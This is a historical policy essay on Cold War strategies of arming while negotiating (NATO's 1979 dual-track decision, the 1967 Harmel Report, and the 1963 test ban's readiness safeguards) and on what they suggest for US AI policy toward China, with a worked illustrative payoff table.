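# NATO's 1979 dual-track decision and other Cold War hedges as precedents for AI policy toward China

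## Why states arm and negotiate at the same time

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies several times built weapons while offering to limit them. The best-known case is the dual-track decision of 12 December 1979, when NATO agreed to deploy 572 US nuclear missiles in Europe and offered Moscow talks on limiting such missiles. Earlier cases include the 1963 nuclear test ban and the talks that led to the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Each time, Western leaders had to choose a policy without knowing what Soviet leaders wanted. Some writers on AI now recommend a similar approach to China, and the Cold War cases show how such a policy works and what its drawbacks are.

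### A rival's intentions

A government that knew its rival's plans would have little need to arm and negotiate at the same time. Sebastian Rosato's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Belfer Center, 2015) explains that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they have reasons to hide them and can lie if pressed. A state's actions don't settle the matter either. Robert Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) points out that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Western leaders took North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand the communist world. Later evidence indicates that he authorized it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist.

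Friendly acts are also hard to interpret. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because cooperation lets it avoid opposition and keep growing. It then behaves much like a rising state without hostile aims.

Even a correct reading of another state's intentions can go out of date. Leaders content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, as Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, and new leaders or new opportunities may change a state's aims. Rosato, at the pessimistic end of the debate, concludes from all this that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to his longer article in *Correspondence*, and Yoder, himself doubtful, describes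 much of the literature as confident that states with compatible goals can recognize each other. The case for arming and negotiating together does not depend on Rosato's conclusion, only on the weaker premise that a government must often act before it knows another state's intentions.

A state can do itself harm by misjudging a rival's intentions in either direction. Showing restraint toward a rival bent on advantage invites exploitation. If the rival would have accepted limits, arming against it wastes money and may create the hostility the weapons were meant to guard against. Political scientists call this last problem the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes. Any navy that large also threatened every other state with a coast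 or colonies, whatever the British intended.

A hedge, in the sense used here, is a policy meant to turn out tolerably whether the rival proves willing to accept limits or bent on advantage. Its arming track builds or deploys capability. Its negotiating track offers limits or talks to the rival. (The word has another life in the study of Asian politics. The scholars whom Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) survey mostly apply "hedging" to secondary states that avoid taking sides between great powers.)

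The two tracks have to affect each other. Yoder restates the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. If the rival expects the new weapons to arrive no matter what it concedes, it has no reason to concede anything.

### Three jobs for the arming track

Governments have asked the arming track to do at least three different things, often within the same program and sometimes within the same speech.

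One purpose of arming while negotiating is insurance against failed talks or a collapsed agreement. For this purpose, the capability's military value at that point matters, and the rival's opinion of it hardly does. Insurance can also make agreement easier to reach. Jervis notes that a state that can survive being cheated does not have to arm out of fear that the other side will, so it can wait and see what the other side does. Insurance does not always require deployment. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (2025), David Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, writes about nuclear talks with Russia and China. He recommends a separate package of "contingency-only" preparations, to be activated if Russia attempts a breakout (a sudden move beyond agreed limits) or China nears parity without slowing its buildup.

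Arming can also give a state leverage by changing its rival's calculations while talks are under way. Cooper uses proposals for a nuclear freeze as an example. In 1967 the Johnson administration, ahead in nuclear forces and behind in missile defense, proposed freezing nuclear forces and giving up missile defense. Moscow refused and suggested equal, lower force levels, with missile defense left out of the negotiations. By the early 1980s the two sides' advantages had reversed, and so had their proposals. Moscow favored a freeze, while the Reagan administration wanted equal cuts and no new constraint on missile defense. On Cooper's reading, a state that is ahead or catching up sees little reason to accept limits until its rival shows that the race will end in stalemate.

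Amy Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that arming brings the other side to terms as reliably as advocates suppose. She argues that they tend to start from a successful treaty, then look back for earlier weapons spending and credit it with the success. A weaker side can also build more weapons instead of agreeing to limits, and the Soviet Union did expand some of its forces while accepting limits on others. Cooper himself concedes that causality is hard to assess. His examples do support a more modest claim, that relative strength shapes what each side asks for.

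The third job is to reassure one's own side. (Yoder and other theorists use "reassurance" for signals sent to the rival.) Allies may fear that a great power will bargain away their security, and legislators may refuse to accept a treaty unless the government keeps up its defenses. The 1979 decision was partly meant to reassure allies. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The imbalance of terror*, it ended years of argument over how to strengthen NATO's deterrent and its members' confidence in it. Domestic support is also the first element of Cooper's strategy. He would present limited arms racing to Americans as a middle way between accepting nuclear inferiority and seeking superiority.

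### When the jobs conflict

A program that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. The simplest form of leverage is a bargaining chip, a weapons program that a state continues partly so that it can trade it away. The state must be prepared to give up the program, which would then no longer provide insurance.

Some supporters of Safeguard, the American missile defense system of the early 1970s, saw it as evidence of a firm US commitment to missile defense, while others saw it as something to give up in the talks. Woolf observes that it could not have been both. A decade later, some supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research program on missile defense, addressed this choice openly. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* argued that no conceivable Soviet offer could justify giving the program up. A government that believes this about a weapon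 may still frighten its rival with it, but cannot trade it away in a deal.

Governments can also make the opposite mistake of defending a doubtful weapon as a bargaining chip. Herbert Scoville (1977) complained that this had become the most effective justification for a weapon, particularly once its military value was in question. The MX, a large US land-based missile, later fitted his description fairly well. In 1983 a presidential commission acknowledged that a missile vulnerable to attack could undermine stability. It nonetheless recommended putting the MX in vulnerable silos, partly because it thought the missile could help negotiators win reductions in heavy Soviet missiles. That argument helped persuade Congress, but Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel the MX, and the treaty that came out of the negotiations in 1991 did not restrain it.

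Arming to reassure allies can complicate negotiation, because the allies may want the weapons that negotiators propose to trade. Woolf notes that in 1979 NATO said it needed to modernize its missiles even if Moscow limited its own. Complete success in the talks would therefore have deprived several allied governments of something they thought they needed. In a November 1981 letter to the London *Times*, the historian Michael Howard warned that NATO was turning acceptance of the missiles into a symbol of loyalty to the alliance. A government can hardly drop such a weapon on military grounds without seeming disloyal. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, summarizes Howard's remedy as relying less on building weapons than on transatlantic consensus. The missiles also failed to reassure many voters, who thought they made nuclear war more likely, and record numbers of them protested.

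### An illustrative calculation

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a hedge works better than arming or negotiating alone. Suppose the rival is willing to accept limits with probability *p* and unwilling with probability 1 − *p*. A willing rival prefers mutual restraint to gaining an advantage while the other side holds back. The government has to choose its policy before it learns which kind of rival it faces.

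| Policy | Rival willing | Rival unwilling | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate only | 10 | −20 | 30*p* − 20 |
| Arm only | −5 | 0 | −5*p* |
| Hedge | 6 | −2 | 8*p* − 2 |

The last column weights each payoff by its probability. For negotiating alone, that is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. The hedge beats arming alone when 8*p* − 2 is greater than −5*p*, which means *p* is above 2/13, or about 0.15. It beats negotiating alone when 8*p* − 2 is greater than 30*p* − 20, which means *p* is below 9/11, or about 0.82. Between those two values, the hedge is the best of the three options.

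If the rival is as likely to be willing as unwilling, negotiating only has an expected value of −5, arming only −2.5 and the hedge 2. The hedge is the best of the three only when the state doesn't know whether the rival is willing, because in each column another policy does better. If the rival turns out to have been willing, critics can say that the arming was unnecessary, and if it turns out to have been unwilling, they can say the same of the talks.

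The range depends on the payoffs. Jervis regarded the fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. The calculation supports his view, since if the loss from exploitation were 100 instead of 20, the hedge would beat negotiating until *p* reached about 0.96. The payoff most open to dispute is the 6, which assumes that a willing rival sees new weapons arriving and still agrees to a decent bargain. If the weapons frighten the rival so much that this payoff drops to 0, the hedge is best only when *p* is between about 0.29 and 0.64. If the payoff falls below −3.5, the hedge is never the best option.

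Such a table simplifies a lot. It treats *p* as fixed, although the policy itself may change what the government learns. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) uses a formal model to show that limited containment can reduce a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation, which makes any cooperation better evidence of its aims. But arming can make a willing rival unwilling. The table also omits a third type of rival, described by Jervis, which has defensive motives but which no reasonable concession would make feel safe. Conciliating such a state can be as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor. Finally, the table assumes one decision and one rival, and leaves out the need to hold allies together and the risk that arming causes an accidental war.

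The conclusion also depends on which outcomes are compared. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone, and if both built, and it favored a British railway. It omitted the case in which neither side built.

### Chronology, 1963 to 1987

The main events concern intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and the agreements that came before them. INF are land-based missiles that can reach across Europe but not across the Atlantic.

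| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Washington undertakes to stay able to resume them. |
| December 1967 | NATO adopts the Harmel Report, which joins military defense and détente (the relaxation of tension with the Soviet bloc) in one policy. |
| August 1969 | The US Senate saves the Safeguard missile defense system by a single vote. |
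| 1972 | Washington and Moscow sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. |
| 1976 | The Soviet Union starts to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that can reach all of Western Europe. |
| 12 December 1979 | NATO takes the dual-track decision. |
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the zero option: NATO will forgo its new missiles if Moscow gives up its own of the same class. |
| November 1983 | US deployments begin in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walk out. |
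| March 1985 | The talks resume. |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty, which bans land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. |

This history appeals to people who are unsure how seriously Beijing takes catastrophic AI risk (AI-aided biological or cyber attacks, say, or humans losing control of AI systems), because they can hedge without first settling that doubt. China is also a rising power, and Yoder argues that cooperative gestures from rising powers are the hardest to trust. He describes how American uncertainty about China has already led to competitive hedging. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* borrows the Cold War term and calls for a "dual-track strategy" in which the United States would take these dangers seriously while still competing for the lead in AI. Ahead of US–Chinese talks on AI in September 2026, the Center for American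 Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the talks required mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Cold War arms control worked on the same assumption. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts less weight on a bargain. It considers identical US and Chinese commitments far less important for now than each country getting better at building AI safely, and would have the two governments share selected information on emerging threats and on ways to detect dangerous capabilities.

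## How the 1967 Harmel Report made defense and détente one policy

In 1967 NATO's fifteen members did not agree about the Soviet Union. Governments that thought Moscow dangerous could see talks as weakness, while those that thought it was mellowing could see new weapons as provocation. An alliance that wants to arm and negotiate at the same time therefore needs a shared doctrine that explains why the two belong together and that every member can defend at home. NATO adopted one that December, titled "The Future Tasks of the Alliance". It is better known as the Harmel Report, after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who proposed the study behind it.

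### The crisis of 1966 and 1967

On 7 March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told President Johnson that France was pulling its forces out of NATO's integrated command and that all foreign forces in France must come under French command. France remained a member of the alliance. According to the State Department's historians, Johnson saw nothing to gain from arguing and concentrated on rebuilding NATO's military side with the other members, who moved its headquarters out of France.

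De Gaulle's reasons for withdrawing were as awkward for NATO as the withdrawal itself. As the historian Lawrence Kaplan (2007) explains, de Gaulle believed that military confrontation with the Soviet bloc belonged to the past and that Moscow could become a partner in a new European order. If he was right, NATO had no clear purpose. In *Détente versus Alliance* (1998), the French historian Frédéric Bozo calls the trouble fundamentally a crisis of legitimacy. The American war in Vietnam made the crisis worse. By 1967 most allies opposed the war, largely because they sensed that it was drawing troops and money away from Europe.

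Another worry was Article 13 of the NATO treaty, which let any member leave on a year's notice once the treaty had been in force for twenty years, in 1969. *Harmel Report*, NATO's own short history of the episode, calls the fear that the alliance would then cease to exist unjustified, since the article only allowed individual members to leave. But governments still had to persuade voters that membership was worth keeping. *The Harmel Study*, a secret 1967 CIA memo since declassified, said the point of a reappraisal was to "resell" the alliance to European electorates.

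### How fifteen governments wrote it

Smaller members had already asked for a greater say. In 1956 a committee of three recommended that the allies consult one another earlier, but Kaplan notes that the alliance largely ignored this advice for a decade. Harmel made his proposal in November 1966 and was careful to seek France's support. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, agreed in December on the condition that the study not lead to political integration. According to the CIA analysts, he later regretted agreeing.

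NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, chaired the Harmel study. Four subgroups studied East–West relations, relations among the allies, defense policy, and events outside the NATO area. Rapporteurs wrote the subgroups' reports on their own responsibility, without committing the governments involved. The Scandinavians objected to a West German rapporteur for East–West relations, so a British and a West German official shared the job.

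No government in that subgroup doubted that the allies still needed NATO as a military deterrent. But many thought the public, especially young people, did not understand this well enough, and they wanted a second justification based on managing détente. They disagreed about how to manage it. Britain, Canada, Denmark and Norway wanted NATO to work toward a settlement with Moscow, while West Germany, with French backing, preferred to deal with Eastern governments one by one.

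The allies disagreed most sharply over how united they should be. Paul-Henri Spaak, a former NATO secretary general who wrote the report on relations among the allies, wanted members to adopt a "common policy" on current issues. France objected vehemently, and Denmark and Canada sided with France. Couve, the French foreign minister, told the US ambassador in Paris that France was ready for a "showdown". When an American and a Belgian official condensed the four reports into sixteen pages in October, the French representative rejected the summary even as a starting point.

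Few governments wanted a confrontation with France. West Germany did not want to risk an alliance that included France, and the Scandinavians valued France as a counterweight to West Germany. Britain was applying to join the Common Market and feared that a dispute would hurt its chances (France effectively vetoed the application that December). Over a weekend in November, Belgian and French officials agreed on wording that called for the alliance to strengthen its cohesion without controlling national policy. Representatives of the fifteen members then spent twelve hours drafting a report for their ministers. Kaplan thinks France reluctantly accepted the report to avoid further isolation.

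The United States had hoped for a more ambitious report. In a State Department telegram of September 1967, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked for a "careful balance between detente and deterrence". He also wanted at least one major proposal from each subgroup, and warned the subgroups against settling for the lowest common denominator of fifteen national positions. The American rapporteur proposed a permanent NATO committee on arms control, which only France opposed, but the final report created no new bodies.

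### The argument of the text

Ministers approved *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967) on 14 December. Its fifth paragraph gave the alliance two functions. One was to keep enough military strength and political solidarity to deter aggression, and to defend members if deterrence failed. The other was to seek a more stable relationship with the East in which the underlying political disputes, above all the division of Germany, could be resolved.

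The ministers argued that military strength would create a climate of stability and confidence in which the allies could pursue a settlement. This reasoning underlies the report's best-known sentence, "Military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary." The ministers called collective defense the necessary condition for relaxing tensions, but they did not make defense depend on progress in détente.

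The Harmel Report took no position on Soviet intentions. It said that Soviet doctrine had changed the nature of the confrontation but not the basic problems, and that there was ground for hope that Eastern governments "may eventually" see the advantages of a settlement. Both optimists and pessimists about Moscow could accept this wording. An alliance needs such language to hedge, because supporters of the policy have to agree on what to do even when they disagree about what the rival wants.

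The report's wording shows the compromises with France. In place of Spaak's common policy, the ministers stated that sovereign allies "are not obliged to subordinate their policies to collective decision". An earlier draft had declared that the way to peace was "not to dissolve existing groupings" but to use them for détente, which the CIA analysts took as an attack on de Gaulle's foreign policy. The ministers dropped the statement about dissolving groupings but kept the idea of using them for détente.

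The Harmel doctrine is incomplete by Schelling's standard that a threat works only alongside a believable promise. It explains why NATO may negotiate while armed, but does not specify which weapons NATO would give up for which Soviet concessions. In 1979 NATO went further and tied an offer of talks to a particular deployment.

### What each government gained

The formula let governments support one policy for different reasons. Kaplan writes that American officials did not believe the Cold War had changed enough for détente to rank equally with defense. They accepted the report because the Vietnam War had strained the country at home and they hoped for European and Soviet help in ending it. De Gaulle wanted détente but disliked NATO coordinating it, and the text left him free to pursue his own.

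Haftendorn, a German political scientist who has written a detailed history of the crisis, reports that several allies would no longer support West Germany's position on the German question. When the West Germans worried that the division of their country would be forgotten, these allies answered that détente would make a solution more likely. They mainly wanted to revive political and cultural ties with Eastern Europe, but they also hoped for markets there. In Kaplan's account, West Germany decided during the Harmel negotiations to play down reunification, and Ostpolitik, Willy Brandt's opening to East Germany and the Soviet Union, grew out of that decision.

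Historians who have used the archives judge the report a success, though they differ in emphasis. Haftendorn treats it as both a reaction to France's withdrawal and an attempt to adapt the alliance to détente. Bozo sees it as a turning point because it added the management of European security to NATO's original task of defending its members. In *Crisis and Opportunity* (2004), Andreas Wenger, a Swiss scholar of security policy, credits talks among the United States, Britain and West Germany with producing the consensus on strategy, troop levels and nuclear consultation, and the Harmel exercise with restoring the alliance's political purpose. He also argues that NATO's recovery helped turn détente from an accommodation between two superpowers into a European process.

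Kaplan makes the strongest claim for the report, suggesting that Moscow was in effect responding to its message when it helped to end the Cold War. He offers no Soviet evidence for this. The narrower claim that the report helped to hold the alliance together has much better support in the records.

### Did the formula only hide the disagreement?

The same drafting history also allows a less favorable reading. The allies had disagreed about how far détente could go and how much say NATO should have in it, and they adopted a sentence that settled neither question. A few weeks before the ministers met, the Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, already thought nothing significant could come of the exercise, and Luxembourg expected only some face-saving statements.

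The Harmel Report calls defense and détente complementary but gives ministers no rule for deciding which should give way when they conflict. For a hedge, this is the most serious omission. The two policies may be complementary in general and still conflict over a particular decision. An ally might want to delay a weapon because talks are going well, or suspend talks because the other side has just used force.

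The Harmel Report set one priority, placing the Alliance's unity above negotiation. In the seventh paragraph, the ministers wrote that "the pursuit of détente must not be allowed to split the Alliance". They gave no similar warning about arming, although that can also divide an alliance. Protests later showed this after NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new missiles.

Defenders of the formula's vagueness can point out that Spaak had written a clearer text and the allies could not agree on it. Insisting on his text might have pushed France further away from NATO just before members gained the right to leave. A loose formula may also last longer. NATO's history describes the military strategy that the alliance adopted in parallel as so flexible that it remained valid until the end of the Cold War, and attributes the same philosophy to the Harmel Report. This explains why governments could sign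 the formula. Within a year, a crisis tested whether it could also guide them.

### Troop reductions and the invasion of Czechoslovakia

In the thirteenth paragraph of the Harmel Report, the ministers promised to study arms control, including balanced force reductions, which gave NATO itself a part in negotiation. At Reykjavik in June 1968, ministers of the countries in NATO's joint defense program called on the Soviet Union and its allies to join the search for an agreement (*Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*, 1968). They also held that NATO should not reduce its overall military capability except as part of mutual cuts. According to the June 1968 communiqué, France endorsed only some paragraphs of the document, and did not endorse the invitation or the rule against one-sided reductions.

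That rule also mattered inside the alliance, where members had been cutting forces on their own. An offer to trade troop reductions gave governments an argument against cutting troops without getting anything in return. In five years the United States had reduced its force in Europe by 25 percent, and Britain's Army of the Rhine had shrunk from 53,000 to 48,000. Belgium had decided to bring home two of its six brigades in West Germany. These figures come from a CIA memo of November 1968, *Response of the NATO countries to the invasion of Czechoslovakia*, which the online archive CVCE reproduces.

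Eight weeks after Reykjavik, on the night of 20 August, the Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop the reforms of Alexander Dubček's government. *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (1968), an assessment by NATO diplomats, judged the overriding Soviet motive to be defensive, a fear that the Eastern bloc was eroding. This gave the diplomats little reassurance, because they had not known of the decision until the invasion began, and Soviet leaders had seriously misjudged how Czechoslovaks would react. They concluded that the range of possible Soviet moves had widened, and that members should keep making clear what would follow an attack on any of them.

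Allies emphasized different parts of the doctrine. At an October meeting of the Western European Union, a defense grouping of Britain and six continental states, the French minister condemned the invasion but called détente the only possible policy. The British foreign secretary asked for stronger defenses, as CVCE recounts. NATO's ministers kept both defense and détente in their communiqué of November 1968. They announced improvements in manpower and equipment and acknowledged that they had reduced contacts with the invading states, but they kept détente as the goal and went on preparing for troop talks, whose prospects had suffered a "severe set back". By then, according to the CIA analysts, the allies had also adopted a political assessment that approved of détente only so long as it did not jeopardize allied solidarity.

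The allies did less to strengthen their forces than the communiqué promised, and CIA analysts saw "far more promise than performance". Of the four or five allies that had pledged something concrete, only Greece offered anything close to a clear net gain, while Belgium only postponed its cuts. The analysts thought the invasion had halted NATO's slow disintegration, but they credited the Soviet threat for that. They wrote that, for the moment, it was beside the point whether the Harmel work would have given the alliance new purpose.

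So 1968 is weak evidence that the doctrine created unity. The doctrine did give ministers a position to return to after the shock had passed, without disowning either track. In April 1969 they restated the alliance's "dual task" of defense and the search for a stable peace, in a communiqué reproduced in Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament. France had already declared that, barring a radical change in East–West relations, the alliance must continue as long as it appeared necessary, and no member withdrew in 1969.

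The troop talks moved slowly. In December 1969 ministers conceded that their offer had "led to no result", according to Hansard's *European Security Proposed Conference*. They renewed it in Rome in May 1970 on the condition that reductions be reciprocal, cover both foreign and local troops in the area, and come with adequate verification, so that each side could check the other's compliance (Hansard 1970). Negotiations opened in Vienna in 1973. Kaplan contrasts Soviet conduct there with Moscow's eagerness at the parallel conference on European security, where it sought recognition of its postwar borders and obtained it in the Helsinki agreement of 1975. The Vienna talks continued until 1989 and ended without a treaty.

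## How the 1963 test ban kept the ability to resume testing

The Harmel Report called on the allies to stay armed while they negotiated, but did not specify which capabilities they should keep. American officials had done so in detail four years earlier for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which limited the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to underground nuclear tests. To win Senate approval, President Kennedy promised four treaty safeguards, meaning national measures that a government commits itself to when it accepts a treaty. They were not part of the treaty text, and Moscow had no say in them. One was readiness to resume, a maintained ability to restart a restricted activity quickly if the other side breaks or leaves the agreement. American officials wanted it because an earlier halt in testing had ended badly for them.

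### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Radioactive fallout turned opinion in many countries against testing, especially after an American explosion in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. President Eisenhower replied in August that the United States would stop for a year if Moscow and London did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, after all three governments had first conducted more tests.

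The moratorium rested on these announcements, not a treaty. While it lasted, Washington saved money on its test sites. In January 1960 the Defense Department decided it could no longer justify keeping the Pacific site at Eniwetok ready to resume atmospheric or underwater tests within 12 months. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed the weapons, planned to cut the site's running costs from $8.6 million a year to about $5 million.

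On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It exploded 45 devices in two months, including the largest bomb ever detonated. William Ogle's 1985 history of the American return to testing describes a Soviet program that appeared to have been carefully prepared. The United States had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific, and found it expensive and "technically agonizing" to start again.

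American underground tests began within about two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but atmospheric tests did not begin until April 1962, nearly eight months after it. Poor preparation explains only part of that delay, because Kennedy also had strong political reasons to put off atmospheric tests. The tests themselves show the lack of preparation more clearly. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947–1997*, records that a series planned for three months took six, even though the testers had shortened it considerably. Several rockets carrying devices to high altitude failed, and by the final shot no spare missiles remained. The series cost more than $250 million. The government would have spent much of that anyway, but the few million dollars a year it saved at Eniwetok were small by comparison.

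### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The Geneva negotiators set out to ban all tests but failed, mainly because they could not agree on verification. Other countries can detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but an underground explosion shows up mostly as a tremor, and a small one can look like an earthquake.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection. Data from American underground tests that autumn seemed to show that earthquakes and explosions were much harder to tell apart than the scientists had thought. When the Americans presented the data in Geneva in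 January 1959, the Soviet delegation called it a diversion.

The Air Force office responsible for the American figures had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that several years passed before a reevaluation revealed the mistake. In the meantime, the overestimate strengthened the case for more inspections.

The dispute eventually narrowed to how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory each year. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20, and the Soviet Union usually offered three. Late in 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer and said each country should rely on its own instruments. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev reopened the subject in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 but would allow only two or three inspections. American officials had come down to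 between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

The American figure of 20 inspections came from sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies about 100 tremors a year. If five of these were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 inspections would have given them a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one test site. The chance falls to 35 percent with eight inspections, 23 percent with five and 14 percent with three. Intelligence could have improved these odds by directing inspectors to the most likely sites. Even a fairly small risk of exposure might also have deterred a government from cheating, and Eisenhower had asked only for "a reasonable level of deterrence". By this rough calculation, the last gap between Kennedy's five and Khrushchev's three was modest.

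Both governments had concerns about inspection beyond the odds of catching a violation. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that inspection was a way to bring in spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Conservative Republicans in the U.S. Senate had demanded an ironclad system.

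A ban that left out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had urged such a ban in January 1959, and Eisenhower offered a version that April. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Khrushchev and Kennedy, and Kennedy had called for better relations in a speech that Khrushchev praised. The negotiators in Moscow finished their work within two weeks, on 25 July.

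### The Joint Chiefs' conditions

Kennedy still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could probably have denied him those. In April 1963 they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could preserve American superiority. Burr and Montford think the Chiefs' opposition at the Senate hearings would have doomed the treaty. Kennedy was worried about this before the Moscow talks opened. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange* (2007) describes a recording of a 9 July meeting in which he discusses the Chiefs' opposition and the coming debate in Congress.

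A week after the signing, the Chiefs came round. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August, tested the agreement against four criteria:

1. The Soviet Union should not hold, or be able to gain, a significant lead in an important weapons technology that the treaty would prevent the United States from overcoming.
2. Successful Soviet cheating should not seriously upset the military balance.
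3. The United States should be able to withdraw without undue delay.
4. If the treaty did not fully meet the first two criteria, it should bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw some military disadvantages in the 1963 test ban. They believed that the Soviet Union led in very powerful weapons, that the United States could not catch up under the ban, and that Soviet scientists could use underground tests to erase an American lead in small weapons. But the Chiefs had never considered the largest weapons important, and they judged the United States clearly ahead in its overall ability to wage strategic nuclear war. They expected little harm from cheating if safeguards were adequate. They were satisfied with the right to withdraw on 90 days' notice, although they still worried that the Soviet Union might leave suddenly and carry out a full series of atmospheric tests.

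The Chiefs accepted the treaty for political reasons. They held that it might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and that these possible gains offset the technical losses. Their most serious reservation was also political, a fear that "a euphoria in the West" would make Americans and their allies unwilling to keep paying for defense.

They therefore asked for four safeguards, which officials came to know by letter:

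- **Safeguard A:** "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing.
- **Safeguard B:** modern nuclear laboratories with programs that would attract and keep good scientists.
- **Safeguard C:** the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
- **Safeguard D:** better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

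Only Safeguard C was a contingency plan of the kind Cooper recommends, because it prepared the United States to resume testing depending largely on what Moscow did. Safeguard A committed the United States to an active weapons program however well the Soviet Union behaved. The package gave the country insurance, but it also reassured the American military and the Senate.

Kennedy gave the Senate his assurances on all four safeguards in September. Edward Teller, the physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, and the Republican right attacked the treaty. But in the floor debate, reproduced in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty -Understandings* (1963), a speaker said that all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States had nuclear superiority. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

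It is hard to tell how many of those votes the safeguards won, because the administration also campaigned hard and the treaty was popular. But the treaty would have failed if 15 supporters had switched, and the Chiefs' public opposition could plausibly have moved that many.

### What the readiness program maintained

Safeguard C became the National Nuclear Test Readiness Program, which the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission ran together. The Defense Department was responsible for aircraft, ships, missiles and weather data. The commission was responsible for arming and firing the devices, for most of the nuclear weapons, and for public safety away from the test site. The program kept launch pads and assembly buildings on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, a rocket facility on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, and aircraft equipped as flying laboratories. Crews practiced in joint exercises.

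By 1965 the United States had what the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) calls a "GO + 2 months" capability. It could have started dropping test devices from aircraft and launching some by missile two months after an order to resume, far quicker than in 1961 and 1962.

In October 1968, a revised plan shifted the program's emphasis from airdrops to high-altitude explosions, which would show how warheads for missile defense performed. These were harder to prepare, and the plan's proposed tests would take place between two and 24 months after an order to resume testing.

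A year later the two agencies cut the program, citing technical reasons and budget pressure, and accepted that resuming tests would take longer. They reduced contractor support by about half, keeping a minimum of key people, and ended the joint exercises. They stopped maintaining the stock of rockets that would have collected samples from test clouds. They would develop new instruments only as far as prototypes and buy working versions only after a decision to test. The Air Force took over Johnston Atoll, where crews removed the rocket launchers from their pads and stored them.

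By September 1970 the commission had lent most of its buildings at one site in Hawaii to other agencies, including the Post Office, while keeping the right to return. It had disposed of most of its equipment for Pacific tests or put it to other uses, and would have had to buy or borrow replacements to test there again. Planners now expected to need five to six months to prepare the first tests of new devices, and 12 to 14 months to prepare the high-altitude tests of missile defense warheads.

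Those figures are evidence that the United States did not remain ready in the sense the Chiefs had meant. The planned delay for the simpler tests was only two or three months shorter than the actual delay of 1961 and 1962, which had been partly political. The planned delay was also a projection by an organization that no longer held joint exercises. Officials had told Congress that the cuts would lengthen both the wait before testing and the test series itself, and that the success of the series would depend heavily on the time available. They made the choice openly, but it was still the kind of slackening that the Chiefs had warned about in 1963. If a pause in AI development relied on readiness to restart, that readiness could erode in a similar way.

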